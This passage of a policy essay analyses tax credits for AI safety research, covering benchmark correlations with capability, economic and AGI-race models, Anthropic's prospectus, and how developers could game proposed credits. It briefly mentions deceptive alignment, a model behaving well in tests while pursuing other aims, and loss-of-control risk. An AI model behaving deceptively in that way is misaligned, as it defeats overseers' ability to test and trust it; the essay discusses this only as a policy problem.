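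Researchers disagree about how to classify LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Sehwag and colleagues use its ratings to measure capability, while Ren and colleagues counted it as an alignment test in 2024 and found a 62.1% correlation with capability. For decisions about subsidies, the ratings are more useful as a rough measure of what users like. The near-zero correlation between these ratings and restraint in *PropensityBench* would then hint that users don't reward models for restraint, which would be a reason to subsidise it. This evidence is weak because people voting on chat answers never see how an agent behaves when its permitted tool stops working.

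A capability rule could also exclude work that deserves support. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Ren and colleagues found that two tests used in this field had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general capability, and concluded that many of the field's methods are repackaged capability work. But Christiano counted this kind of research among the work that addresses real failures of RLHF. Both could be right, because the tests may measure little more than general capability while the problem of supervising such systems remains unsolved and unprofitable to work on.

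### Is a rough measurement better than a good argument?

The best defence of the method is that without a measured rule, officials would have to decide from written arguments which research counts as safety, and the developers with the most money at stake would write the most persuasive ones. Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against several fields to show how little such arguments settle. For example, one can argue that making a model harder to fool doesn't make it more intelligent, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer, or that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. When they measured correlations with capability, they found a split that no one could have predicted from either argument. Older tests that use tricky or altered text had correlations of 46% to 82%, while the correlations for jailbreak tests were negative.

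This is a persuasive case for measuring the correlation and using the result to turn claims down. If scores on a test rise with capability, developers will probably improve them in the course of business, so a company claiming a credit for such work should have to show what its project added. A low correlation is a much weaker reason to pay than a high one is to refuse. Ren and colleagues say that it doesn't establish that a test is any good, and it also doesn't show whether customers already pay for the improvement. But rejecting every highly correlated test would go too far, because capability may take years to fix a problem and people will be harmed in the meantime.

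The measurements are affordable. Desai and colleagues' whole study used about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI processor, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the results of several tests from around ten well-chosen questions. Cheating is a bigger concern. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on part of a test, a search for improbable patterns of answers caught at least 80% of these runs, but it also flagged one honest model in ten. Catching a model that was cautious on every question also required its earlier results. A developer with millions of dollars in credits at stake could also train on the published questions. To check for this, 500 of MASK's 1,500 questions are kept private, and a tax authority would need to keep back some questions from any test that it paid developers to pass.

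## What economic models say the market will supply

Economic models can show when competition pushes companies to do enough safety work and when it leads them to do too little. This matters for the intuitive claim that profitable safety work needs no subsidy, which is only partly right. Neither these models nor capability tests can measure how much safety work customers already pay for.

### Profitable up to a point

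The subsidy test treats a project as something a developer either does or doesn't do, but most safety work can be done in larger or smaller amounts. For example, a developer can train its model on ten thousand examples of harmful requests or on a million. It keeps adding examples only as long as the next dollar spent earns more than a dollar, regardless of how much outsiders would gain from more.

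Suppose that doubling a developer's safety spending halves its accidents, and that each accident costs outsiders three times as much as it costs the developer. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| Safety spending | Accident costs to the developer | Developer's total cost | Accident costs to outsiders | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 600 | 850 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
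| 200 | 50 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| 400 | 25 | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The developer spends $100 million, because any other amount would cost it more overall. The work is clearly profitable, since raising spending from $50 million to $100 million saves the developer $100 million in accidents. But the best amount for everyone is $200 million. The developer won't spend the second $100 million because it would save only $50 million by doing so, even though outsiders would save another $150 million. The claim that profitable work needs no subsidy therefore holds only for the first $100 million.

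The gap depends on what outsiders gain from the next dollar, which can be very different from what they have gained so far. If the first $40 million of refusal training stopped nearly all the answers that hurt outsiders, the developer's $100 million would be more than was needed to protect them. A developer that points to a large total benefit from its safety work hasn't shown that more of it would help outsiders.

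### Who pays for fewer accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much companies would invest in safety. In its model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly. The developer and the agencies can all make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training data. The developer's data helps every agency, while an agency's data helps only that agency but fits its business better.

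If the developer does very little, an agency with *k* examples loses *Ab*/*k*^β of profit to avoidable accidents and pays λ*k* for the data. It stops where the next example saves exactly what it costs, which gives

*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

- *k* is the number of safety examples the agency pays for.
- β is how quickly accidents become rarer with more data. If β is 1, doubling the examples halves the avoidable accidents.
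- *b* is what avoidable accidents would cost the agency, per unit sold, before it adds any data.
- *A* is how much profit the agency loses for each dollar that its cost per unit rises.
- λ is the cost of one example.

Competition works through *A*. An agency with lower accident costs can profitably sell more trips, some of them to its rivals' customers. It gains from all of those sales, but the ones taken from rivals add nothing to the industry's total. Each agency therefore buys more safety data than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

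If five agencies sell similar trips (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β is 1, the formulas imply that each buys 92% more data than would maximise their joint profit, and 9% more than would maximise that profit plus their customers' gains from the trips. With two agencies, each would buy 29% more than is best for joint profit, but 6% less than is best when customers' gains are included. These results give some support to Trout's argument that competition should produce plenty of safety investment where failures affect buyers.

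But those comparisons ignore any harm that the agencies don't pay for. In an appendix, Tsoy adds a term for harm to consumers that fines don't cover, which can also stand for harm to bystanders. If this harm equals the agencies' own avoidable accident costs, and more data would reduce both at the same rate, the best amount of data is 25% more than the five agencies choose. The answer is less clear if no amount of data can remove a large part of the harm, because cheaper and safer chatbots lead agencies to sell more, and more sales bring more of the harm that remains.

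The developer's problem is that it gains from safety only by charging agencies more, and each agency bargains to keep part of what it saves. Suppose a $6 million project would save the agencies $10 million in total, and the developer can collect half of the savings. It would spend $6 million to earn $5 million, so it doesn't do the project, even though the developer and the agencies together would be $4 million better off if it did. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each one negotiates its own fee after the developer has decided how much to invest.

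In the model, agencies cut back their own work when the developer does more, so this is a weaker reason to subsidise the developer than it seems. Suppose each agency wants the equivalent of 100,000 examples. If the developer supplies 20,000, the agency adds 80,000. If a subsidy leads the developer to supply 40,000, the agency adds 60,000, so its chatbot is no safer and the extra spending only saves the agency money. This differs from relabeling or a windfall, because an auditor would find real safety work that the developer would not otherwise have done.

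A developer with many customers may supply as much data as the agencies want, and the agencies then stop adding data. From then on, subsidising the developer does make the chatbots safer. Tsoy suggests that a government could fund part of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved, since they would share the gains.

### What a 25% subsidy buys

Suppose the agencies together spend $100 million on safety data, the developer's own investment is negligible, and β is 1. A 25% subsidy cuts the net cost of an example from λ to 0.75λ. The agencies then buy 1/√0.75 times as much data as before, or 15.5% more:

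| | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | $100.0m | $115.5m |
| Paid by the government | $0 | $28.9m |
| Paid by the agencies | $100.0m | $86.6m |

The government pays $28.9 million for $15.5 million of extra work, so each subsidy dollar buys about 54 cents of extra work. Most of the money, $25 million, funds work the agencies were already doing.

The result depends on β, which Tsoy doesn't estimate. If β is 2, accidents fall so quickly that there is little left to gain from more data, and each dollar of subsidy adds 37 cents of work. If β is 0.5, it adds 70 cents. The formula never gives more than a dollar, which is about what the reviews of ordinary R&D credits cited by Rao and Simcoe found.

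Even 54 cents can be a good deal. The extra data prevents 13.4% of the avoidable accidents. If avoidable accidents had been causing outsiders $300 million of harm, as in the earlier table, outsiders would gain about $40 million, which is more than the subsidy costs even if we count every subsidy dollar as lost. The subsidy passes this test as long as outsiders were bearing at least $215 million of harm, but that harm is much harder to measure than anything in the agencies' accounts.

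None of these results covers catastrophes. Tsoy restricts the model to smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. An agency can learn what bad legal advice costs because its chatbot gives some every month, but nobody has such a record for engineered pandemics.

The formula still gives a rough idea of what happens when a harm falls almost entirely on strangers: *b* is close to zero, so *k* is too. A 25% subsidy still raises spending by 15.5%, but this adds little when spending is so low. A company that spends $1 million on such a risk would spend $1.155 million with the subsidy. Because a percentage subsidy raises spending in proportion to what companies already spend, it adds the least where they have the weakest reasons to act.

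### When safety competes with speed

In Tsoy's model, safer chatbots are also better products. In other models, developers are in a race, and any money or computing power they spend on safety can't be used to get ahead.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed raises a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed and the risk rises. This is almost the reverse of the travel agency case, where competition led to more safety work.

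When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account of the research published by the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI. If there are fewer competitors than that critical number, companies may use the extra resources to make their systems safer, but if there are more, the extra resources make the race more dangerous. The researchers therefore see a case for supporting developers while limiting how many there are. They also think a public AI project that put safety first could help, partly because private competitors might become more cautious in response.

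*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), compares subsidies for every developer with subsidies for only one. Developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. In the paper's main illustration, both improve with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and a better-performing system is harder to make safe. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are then proportional to

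√(safety computing) / √(performance computing)^θ

where θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If cheaper computing leads a developer to double both kinds, the odds change by a factor of 2^((1 − θ)/2). With θ at 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to about 10.7 to 1. With θ at 1.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1. When all the developers are identical, making computing cheaper for everyone helps safety if θ is below 1 and hurts it if θ is above 1.

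A subsidy for a single developer can do much better, but it may have to be enormous. As that developer's computing gets cheaper, safety gets worse at first, unless θ is low. Once its computing is nearly free, its rivals can no longer compete, so it no longer needs to focus on performance and can spend heavily on safety. The chance of a disaster then approaches zero.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer usually helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more so. With the leading US companies as close together as Amodei describes, a modest subsidy for the most careful of them is more likely to make the race closer than to end it.

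Both race models concern resources that a developer can use for either safety or speed. A credit limited to safety spending also makes safety cheaper relative to speed, which should help. But if a developer responded to a 25% credit as the travel agencies did, it would do $15.5 million of extra safety work and receive $28.9 million. It could spend the remaining $13.4 million on anything, including training its next model faster, which in a race can add to the danger that the safety work is supposed to reduce.

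Developers could make this worse by relabeling performance work as safety research. The credit would then become a general subsidy for computing, with the effects that Jensen and colleagues describe.

I think the two kinds of model fit different products. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be negative, meaning that safety becomes easier as performance improves. Their example is self-driving cars, because few people would buy an unsafe one. A chatbot that invents legal advice would be similarly hard to sell. An agent that could help design a weapon is much closer to the race model, since buyers gain nothing from the safeguards and a competitor can ship without them.

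### Safety research that speeds up capability

Some safety research also makes models more capable, as people argued about RLHF in 2023. Gan (2026) models a case like this numerically in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. One developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the developer takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. Gan assumes a 75% probability of losing control of AI along the way, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%.

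A regulator wants to lower the risk, but it cannot take too much away from customers or delay any stage of progress by more than a year. It also has to fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities and, for each, compares the regulator's fixed choice with the best choice it could have made if it had known which one was true. In three of them, safety research spills over into capability, and each unit of computing spent on safety also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research.

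When customers can use all the computing that becomes free at the end, the regulator's best choice is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. These are some of the results:

| How safety research turns out | Risk of catastrophe with the fixed shares | Reduction missed by not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 58.05% | None |
| Half as productive | 88.38% | None |
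| As expected, but it also advances capability | 58.68% | 5.44 points |

If safety research turns out to be half as productive, the danger is far greater, but the regulator would still have chosen the same shares. The spillover hardly affects the danger, but it changes what the regulator should do because, with these shares, it makes capability progress about 1.8% faster. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less from the safety work than the regulator had allowed for. If the regulator had known this, it could have chosen more safety research without exceeding the loss to customers it had allowed for.

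In this model, the regulator's ignorance leaves it up to 5.90 percentage points worse off. Knowing in advance whether safety research has spillovers would eliminate that loss, but knowing whether the research is unusually weak would not reduce it.

The spillover lets Gan's regulator get more safety, but that regulator controls how the developer divides its computing. A tax authority doesn't have that control, so a tax credit for dual-purpose work might not have the same effect. A developer that gets a credit for research with spillovers keeps the faster progress and doesn't have to use the gain for safety. Gan also models only one developer and represents its rivals by a one-year limit on delays, so the model leaves out the possibility that rivals respond by speeding up.

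In the subsidy test, a spillover raises *v* and may lower *e*. If a project spares outsiders $20 million of harm but also hastens capabilities that cost them $8 million, *e* is only $12 million. The higher *v* makes the developer more likely to pick this project than one with no spillover, and more likely to do it without a credit.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Developers sometimes say that safety work makes money, as Ouyang and colleagues did about InstructGPT. Such claims should be more measured in a prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026.

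Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a prospectus is meant to inform investors about *v*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

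The filing gives mixed evidence about how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Gan reports that Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had delayed releases and limited early access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. Those decisions cost sales, at least for a while. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Anthropic unilaterally postponed training its next model, so the filing was a poor guide to what the company would give up.

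The race models offer one explanation for wanting industry-wide rules. UChicago Harris reports that companies may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. If so, there is reason to doubt that safety is always profitable for a company acting alone.

The finances in the filing are more useful for judging a subsidy. Small firms seem to respond to research credits because they have trouble raising money, but Anthropic has no such trouble. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. A credit would still make each extra safety project cheaper, but it wouldn't enable work that Anthropic couldn't otherwise afford.

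Computing power is scarcer than cash. Anthropic tells investors that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply. At least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, internal work and free users. Gan infers that Anthropic could sell more computing to customers but keeps it for research because it values the research more than the lost revenue.

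If so, safety research costs the company more than the price of the chips. Suppose a safety project uses $10 million of computing that would have been worth $15 million to Anthropic in capability research. A 25% credit pays $2.5 million, so *v* has to exceed $12.5 million before Anthropic prefers the safety project. Based on the recorded cost, the threshold would appear to be only $7.5 million.

The amounts at stake are also hard to estimate. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing, but Gan notes that this figure came from best-effort labels covering a single week. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If research had used as much as 73% of that, safety's 6% would have been about $240 million, and a 25% credit on it about $60 million for the quarter. Anthropic manages its computing as one pool and assesses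 it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor checking a claim for the credit would need records of what each job was for, and Anthropic had only begun to keep them.

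## Two proposals for a US tax credit for AI safety research

Two proposals for a US tax credit would require the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to decide which of a developer's projects count as safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a two-page memo in March 2025. The earlier examples use ARI's 25% rate. Law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel circulated a longer plan the same year and published the final version in 2026. Both proposals rely mainly on rewards. Axios expected lawmakers to prefer financial incentives, because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules.

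### ARI's credit and what Congress did

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit for developers worth 25% of their qualifying spending in eight research areas. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on those areas than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a publicly available policy for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme and could consult NIST, which develops technical standards, and other agencies on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it.

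ARI's main evidence that developers need the incentive comes from OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks from AI, then disbanded the team less than a year later. The team's work was of little use to customers, so it is the kind of research a subsidy should support. But the eight areas also cover a lot of work that OpenAI continued.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Republicans to put the credit into the 2025 reconciliation bill, a package of tax and spending measures. The House left the credit out and added a moratorium on state AI laws, which ARI's *Tax bill preempting state AI laws passes House* criticised and the Senate later removed. The law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 contains no credit for AI safety research. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation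 Law* describes more general business measures, such as faster write-offs for equipment and research.

From 2022, companies had to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years. According to NSF's *Section 174 updates*, they can now deduct the full cost immediately. A profitable AI developer that spends $40 million on research in the United States can cut that year's tax by $8.4 million, at the 21% corporate rate. It saves the same amount whether the research makes its models safer or more powerful, so the deduction gives it no reason to choose safety research.

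Congress has since considered an AI tax credit for training workers rather than for safety research. A bill from February 2026 would cover 30% of what a business spends teaching its employees about AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

### What the eight areas let in

ARI describes each area in a single line. Here are the areas with examples of profitable work that would fit them:

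| Area | What it covers | Profitable work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Making AI systems follow human values | RLHF, refusal training |
| Human-AI collaboration | Effective ways for people and AI to interact | RLHF for helpfulness, chat and voice interfaces |
| AI safety | Robustness and fail-safe mechanisms | Reliability work, especially for agents |
| AI security | Protection from attacks and unauthorised access | Jailbreak filters, protecting a model from theft |
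| Transparency | Interpreting and explaining models | Showing users the sources of an answer |
| Bias and fairness | Finding and reducing discrimination | RLHF against biased answers |
| Data privacy | Methods that preserve privacy | Refusing to reveal addresses, privacy features for businesses |
| AI governance | Oversight and risk management | Controls that let a business supervise its agents |

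Of the three, RLHF fits most easily. OpenAI described InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in a product, so it could truthfully have claimed the work under "AI alignment". Refusal training fits there too, and its defences against attackers also fit under "AI security". Reliability work has the weakest claim under "alignment", but making an agent fail safely clearly falls under "AI safety".

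"Human-AI collaboration" is broader still. A developer that redesigns its coding assistant so that programmers accept more of its suggestions is studying effective interaction between people and AI, though most people would call that product design. Claiming the credit for this work would be relabeling under a narrow definition of safety research, but under ARI's definition the claim could be true, and the government would be paying a windfall for work the developer would have done anyway. A broad definition can therefore reduce false claims without improving the subsidy.

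ARI's two accounts of the plan also describe fairness differently. The memo's fairness area is about discriminatory outcomes, while Haykel's longer explanation in *AI Security Tax Incentives* is about giving all users comparable benefits. Making a chatbot work as well in Hindi as in English would give users more equal benefits, and would also help the developer sell to hundreds of millions of people.

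The Treasury could narrow what qualifies when it writes the detailed definitions. The ordinary US research credit already excludes routine data collection and research done after commercial production begins. Similar exclusions might keep out some of the continual tuning of chatbots already on sale. They would keep out less of the work on a new model, because developers do much of the same RLHF before its release.

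### A $10 million benefit worth $2.1 million

Haykel illustrates the credit with an invented developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax in 2024 and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Applying the 25% rate gives $10 million. But Haykel then calls this the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, which is much less generous than a $10 million credit. A credit comes off the tax bill, while an exemption comes off the income on which the company pays tax:

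| | $10m tax credit | $10m of tax-exempt income |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $1,000m | $990m |
| Tax at 21% | $210.0m | $207.9m |
| Credit | $10.0m | None |
| Tax paid | $200.0m | $207.9m |
| Saving | $10.0m | $2.1m |
| Saving as a share of the $40m | 25% | 5.25% |

To save Matrix $10 million through an exemption, the government would have to exempt about $47.6 million of its income.

This may just be loose wording, since both of ARI's accounts call the incentive a 25% credit. But the difference affects which projects the subsidy can bring about. In the subsidy test, a 25% credit lowered the return needed on a $10 million project to $7.5 million. At 5.25%, the needed return would fall only to $9.475 million, so the project returning $8 million would no longer go ahead. The project returning $12 million, which would go ahead without a subsidy, would still receive $525,000.

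An exemption is also useless to a developer with no taxable profit. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable for loss-making developers, so that the government pays them in cash for any credit above the tax they owe, or letting them transfer or trade it. Those options make sense for a credit, and they would extend its benefit to many of the companies that spend the most on AI.

### How one small project could unlock the whole credit

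ARI calls the rule about the previous year's spending "maintenance of effort", and Haykel writes that it ensures the credit rewards new investment rather than subsidising existing work. But the Matrix example applies the 25% rate to all $40 million, without giving Matrix's 2023 spending. A credit on the increase alone would give Matrix $10 million only if it had spent nothing in 2023.

As applied in the example, the rule gives a developer the credit only if its spending rises from the previous year. A developer that spends $40 million two years in a row gets nothing in the second year, but would get about $10 million if it spent one dollar more that year.

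Suppose a developer spent $40 million on safety research last year and plans to do the same work this year. It also has a $100,000 study of how people use its chat window, which it has always booked as product design. If it now books the study under "human-AI collaboration", its reported safety spending rises to $40.1 million and it receives a credit of $10.025 million, without doing any extra research. If the credit covered only the increase in spending, reclassifying the study would earn it $25,000.

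| Last year | This year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $40m | $0 | $0 |
| $40m | $40.1m, after moving the $100,000 study | $10.025m | $0.025m |
| $20m | $40m, as already planned | $10m | $5m |
| $30m | $40m, with $10m added because of the credit | $10m | $2.5m |

The developer could repeat the trick every year. By reclassifying another $100,000 of existing work each time, it would keep its reported spending just above the previous year's figure and collect about $101 million over the scheme's ten years. By the last year, only $1 million of its reported spending would be work it used to book elsewhere.

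The Chinese R&D programme with the high estimated rate of relabeling had a similar threshold. A company just below one has an unusually strong reason to relabel some of its other spending as research.

A developer might do real research instead. One stuck at $40 million would spend $100,000 on a safety project with no revenue of its own if doing so brought in $10 million. The gate can therefore fund work that customers never will, but only in tiny amounts.

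Congress could fix the gate by paying only for the increase in safety spending. The ordinary research credit already works roughly this way. Its rate is up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. But last year's spending is a poor guide to what a fast-growing developer would have spent this year without the credit. The developer in the third row of the table was going to double its safety spending anyway, and it would still get $5 million.

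A baseline that moves every year also rewards developers for shifting spending between years. With a credit on the increase, a developer that spends a steady $40 million a year gets nothing. If it alternates between $30 million and $50 million, it does the same amount of work overall but collects $5 million every second year, or $12.5 million under the gate.

### What publication would add

The requirement to publish findings is the best part of ARI's proposal, because it can benefit the public even when a company would have done the research without the credit. It also makes the credit less attractive to some of those companies.

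Suppose a $10 million project would return $12 million to a developer that kept its method secret, but only $8 million if competitors could read about it. The developer gains $2 million if it keeps the method secret and forgoes the credit. If it publishes and claims the 25% credit, its cost falls to $7.5 million but it gains only $0.5 million, so it chooses secrecy.

If publishing would reduce the return only to $11 million, the developer gains $3.5 million by publishing and claiming the credit. The government pays $2.5 million for research that didn't need a subsidy, but the credit leads the developer to publish the method, so competitors don't have to work it out for themselves. That may well be worth the price if the method makes their models safer for other people.

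This depends on how much a developer has to reveal. ARI would allow redactions for security, which makes sense for a filter against biological weapons, for example, because attackers could also study what was published. But a developer would also be tempted to redact whatever its competitors most wanted to know. Haykel would leave the standards for publication to the officials who run the credit. Those standards matter because outsiders would learn very little from a vague ten-page paper about a $40 million programme.

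Requiring a public risk policy would probably change less. ARI's memo calls it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Haykel calls it a Preparedness Framework and says it should state what the developer will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such frameworks. These companies would have to keep theirs up to date, which has some value, but the condition wouldn't stop them from claiming the credit for profitable work.

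### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They propose a research credit, modeled on the US credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, and tax breaks for people who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

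The 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties for developers that failed to meet safety standards, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. The published article's abstract mentions only taking back benefits. That fits the article's argument that US policymakers will resist measures that seem to burden American companies alone.

Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, lists the spending the proposed credit would reward: training staff in secure design, research to make systems behave as intended, testing against attacks, and making models' decisions easier to understand. AI safety has no clear moment of success comparable to a regulator's approval of a drug, and the draft argues that waiting for perfect measurements would only favour capability research. It therefore recommends starting with these categories, which are broad but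 verifiable, and refining them later.

That is a reasonable way to start a programme, but "verifiable" can mean simply that an auditor can confirm the work took place. RLHF easily meets that standard. With InstructGPT, OpenAI tried to make a model behave as its users intended, and it could have produced the contractors' invoices to prove that it did the work.

Part of the draft also became outdated within months. It suggested letting companies deduct safety research faster than capability research, but since July 2025 they have been able to deduct all domestic research immediately. To give safety research an advantage, the government would now have to offer a deduction of more than 100% of the cost, or a credit.

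#### Paying the buyers

The credit for buyers raises *v*, the developer's return, without lowering the cost of research. Arbel's April 2026 essay for AI Frontiers gives the example of a business choosing between two models, only one of which comes with a 10% tax credit on all usage. To qualify, a model would need a certificate covering properties that the market may not reward, such as resistance to attacks and safeguards against misuse.

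A tax credit for customers who buy certified agents could help with the rare failures that harm strangers. In the earlier invoice example, the customer had little reason to pay for a safer agent and no practical way to recognise one. A certificate would identify the safer agent, and the credit would give the customer a reason to choose it. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standard for their American customers to get the credit.

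But the credit's cost depends on how much AI people buy, which may have little to do with what the safeguard costs. Suppose a developer sells $500 million of services a year to American businesses, and certification requires a $10 million safeguard that would return $3 million without the credit. A 10% credit on those sales costs the government $50 million a year. If the developer captured a fifth of that through higher prices and extra sales, its return would rise to $13 million and it would build the safeguard, but the government would have paid $50 million to bring about a $10 million project. Once every leading model had a certificate, the credit would no longer affect which model people chose and would mainly encourage them to use more AI.

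The scheme also needs a test for each property on the certificate. One of Arbel's examples is resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training or tests while pursuing other aims. Nobody has a dependable test for that. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet and proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

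#### Taking the money back

Recapture would make a developer repay tax benefits after a serious safety failure. Unlike a credit for spending alone, this gives the developer a reason to care whether its research works. But the repayment is a weak incentive when it is small compared with the harm a failure could cause.

Suppose a developer has received $10 million in credits, and a failure would cost outsiders $200 million. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 5% saves outsiders an average of $10 million a year, but saves the developer only $500,000 in expected repayments. Recapture also doesn't stop a developer from relabeling its product work and keeping the money if it has no accident.

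### Would gaming the credit be irrational?

In the AI Frontiers essay, Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work the most serious objection to these subsidies, and accepts that many safety tests track general capability. Arbel replies that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to redirect modest safety subsidies towards it, especially when doing so could damage their reputations. Arbel adds that the companion article proposes attestation and audit designed to address the problem.

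The first answer is fairly persuasive about diversion, where a developer collects money for safety research and spends it on capability instead. A developer with billions in cash has probably already funded the capability research it considers worthwhile, so another $10 million might make no difference. A scandal could cost it much more than that if the diversion came out.

But relabeling lets the same people carry on with the same work while the tax department describes it differently. With a 25% credit, a developer that relabels $10 million of existing work gains $2.5 million. One that adds a new $10 million safety project returning $8 million gains only $0.5 million. A larger credit makes both options more attractive, so Arbel can't rely on the subsidy being too small to be worth gaming and also expect it to change how a research director assigns engineers and chips.

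The threat to a developer's reputation does matter if the claim is false. US tax law adds a penalty of 75% to any tax a company avoids through fraud. On a false claim worth $2.5 million, the penalty would be about $1.9 million, so cheating would still be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 57%. If exposure also cost the developer $50 million in lost business, a 5% chance of getting caught would make cheating unprofitable on average. Large developers with valuable brands may therefore be unlikely to claim their billing teams as safety researchers.

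The threat of exposure hardly applies to dual-purpose work. A newspaper can't expose a developer for calling RLHF alignment research when the developer has called it that for years and the tax rules classify it that way. Arbel's reply is therefore much stronger against fraud than against the claims developers are most likely to make.

OpenAI's record also suggests that the threat of bad publicity has limited effect. Arbel writes that OpenAI's safety team was promised 20% of the company's computing and got 1% to 2%. The example supports Arbel's argument that the problem is how rich companies allocate resources. But the promise was public, and the risk of embarrassment didn't make OpenAI keep it.

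### What attestation and audit could do

Attestation and audit are a better answer than the claim about irrationality. Attestation requires someone to vouch formally for a claim, which makes it harder for a company to blame a false claim on a vague category or a careless accountant. Eyal and Arbel would also require detailed safety documentation, have the IRS use its experience with research claims, and draw on industry benchmarks as they emerge.

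The IRS does have relevant experience. Roberson, Donatello and colleagues report in *Research Credit Audits* that it has examined claims for the ordinary research credit more closely in recent years and revised the form that companies use. An auditor could ask for a description of each project written before the work began, and check it against the staff and computing that the project used. This would make it harder for companies to relabel a training run as alignment research afterwards.

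Audits could also stop the $100,000 trick. Under the ordinary research credit, companies have to define research the same way in the base years as in the year of the claim. If ARI's credit had that rule, a developer that moved its chat-window study into the safety budget would have to add the study to last year's total too. Both years' totals would then be $40.1 million, and the developer would get no credit. It could still get past the gate by delaying a small project from December to January, so Congress would need to change the gate too.

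Dual-purpose work is harder to audit because an honest description of it can include both purposes. A project plan might say that the team will train a model to follow instructions more closely and refuse dangerous requests. An auditor could confirm that the plan is accurate and still have no obvious way to decide how much of the cost belongs to safety. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and may need retraining or outside experts. Experts could assess whether the project was likely to reduce harm, but they would find it as hard as any auditor to spot a windfall. The work on safetywashing found that benchmarks have their own weakness.

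A government could instead reward a result. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact a* (2025) asked forecasters about tax incentives for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. A developer would gain nothing by moving salaries from one budget to another, because the auditor would examine the model rather than its spending. But the developer would still receive the incentive if the model would have passed without it.

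Arbel argues more broadly that these measures cost little, leave other policies open, and only have to be better than nothing. A credit could easily pass that test if the alternative were nothing, but its cost grows with the amount developers can claim. On the earlier upper estimate, Anthropic alone could collect about $240 million a year for its safety computing, six times the cost of Kraprayoon's fellowship, which could pay for work that no developer wants to sell.

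## The orphan drug credit: a precedent with the same problem

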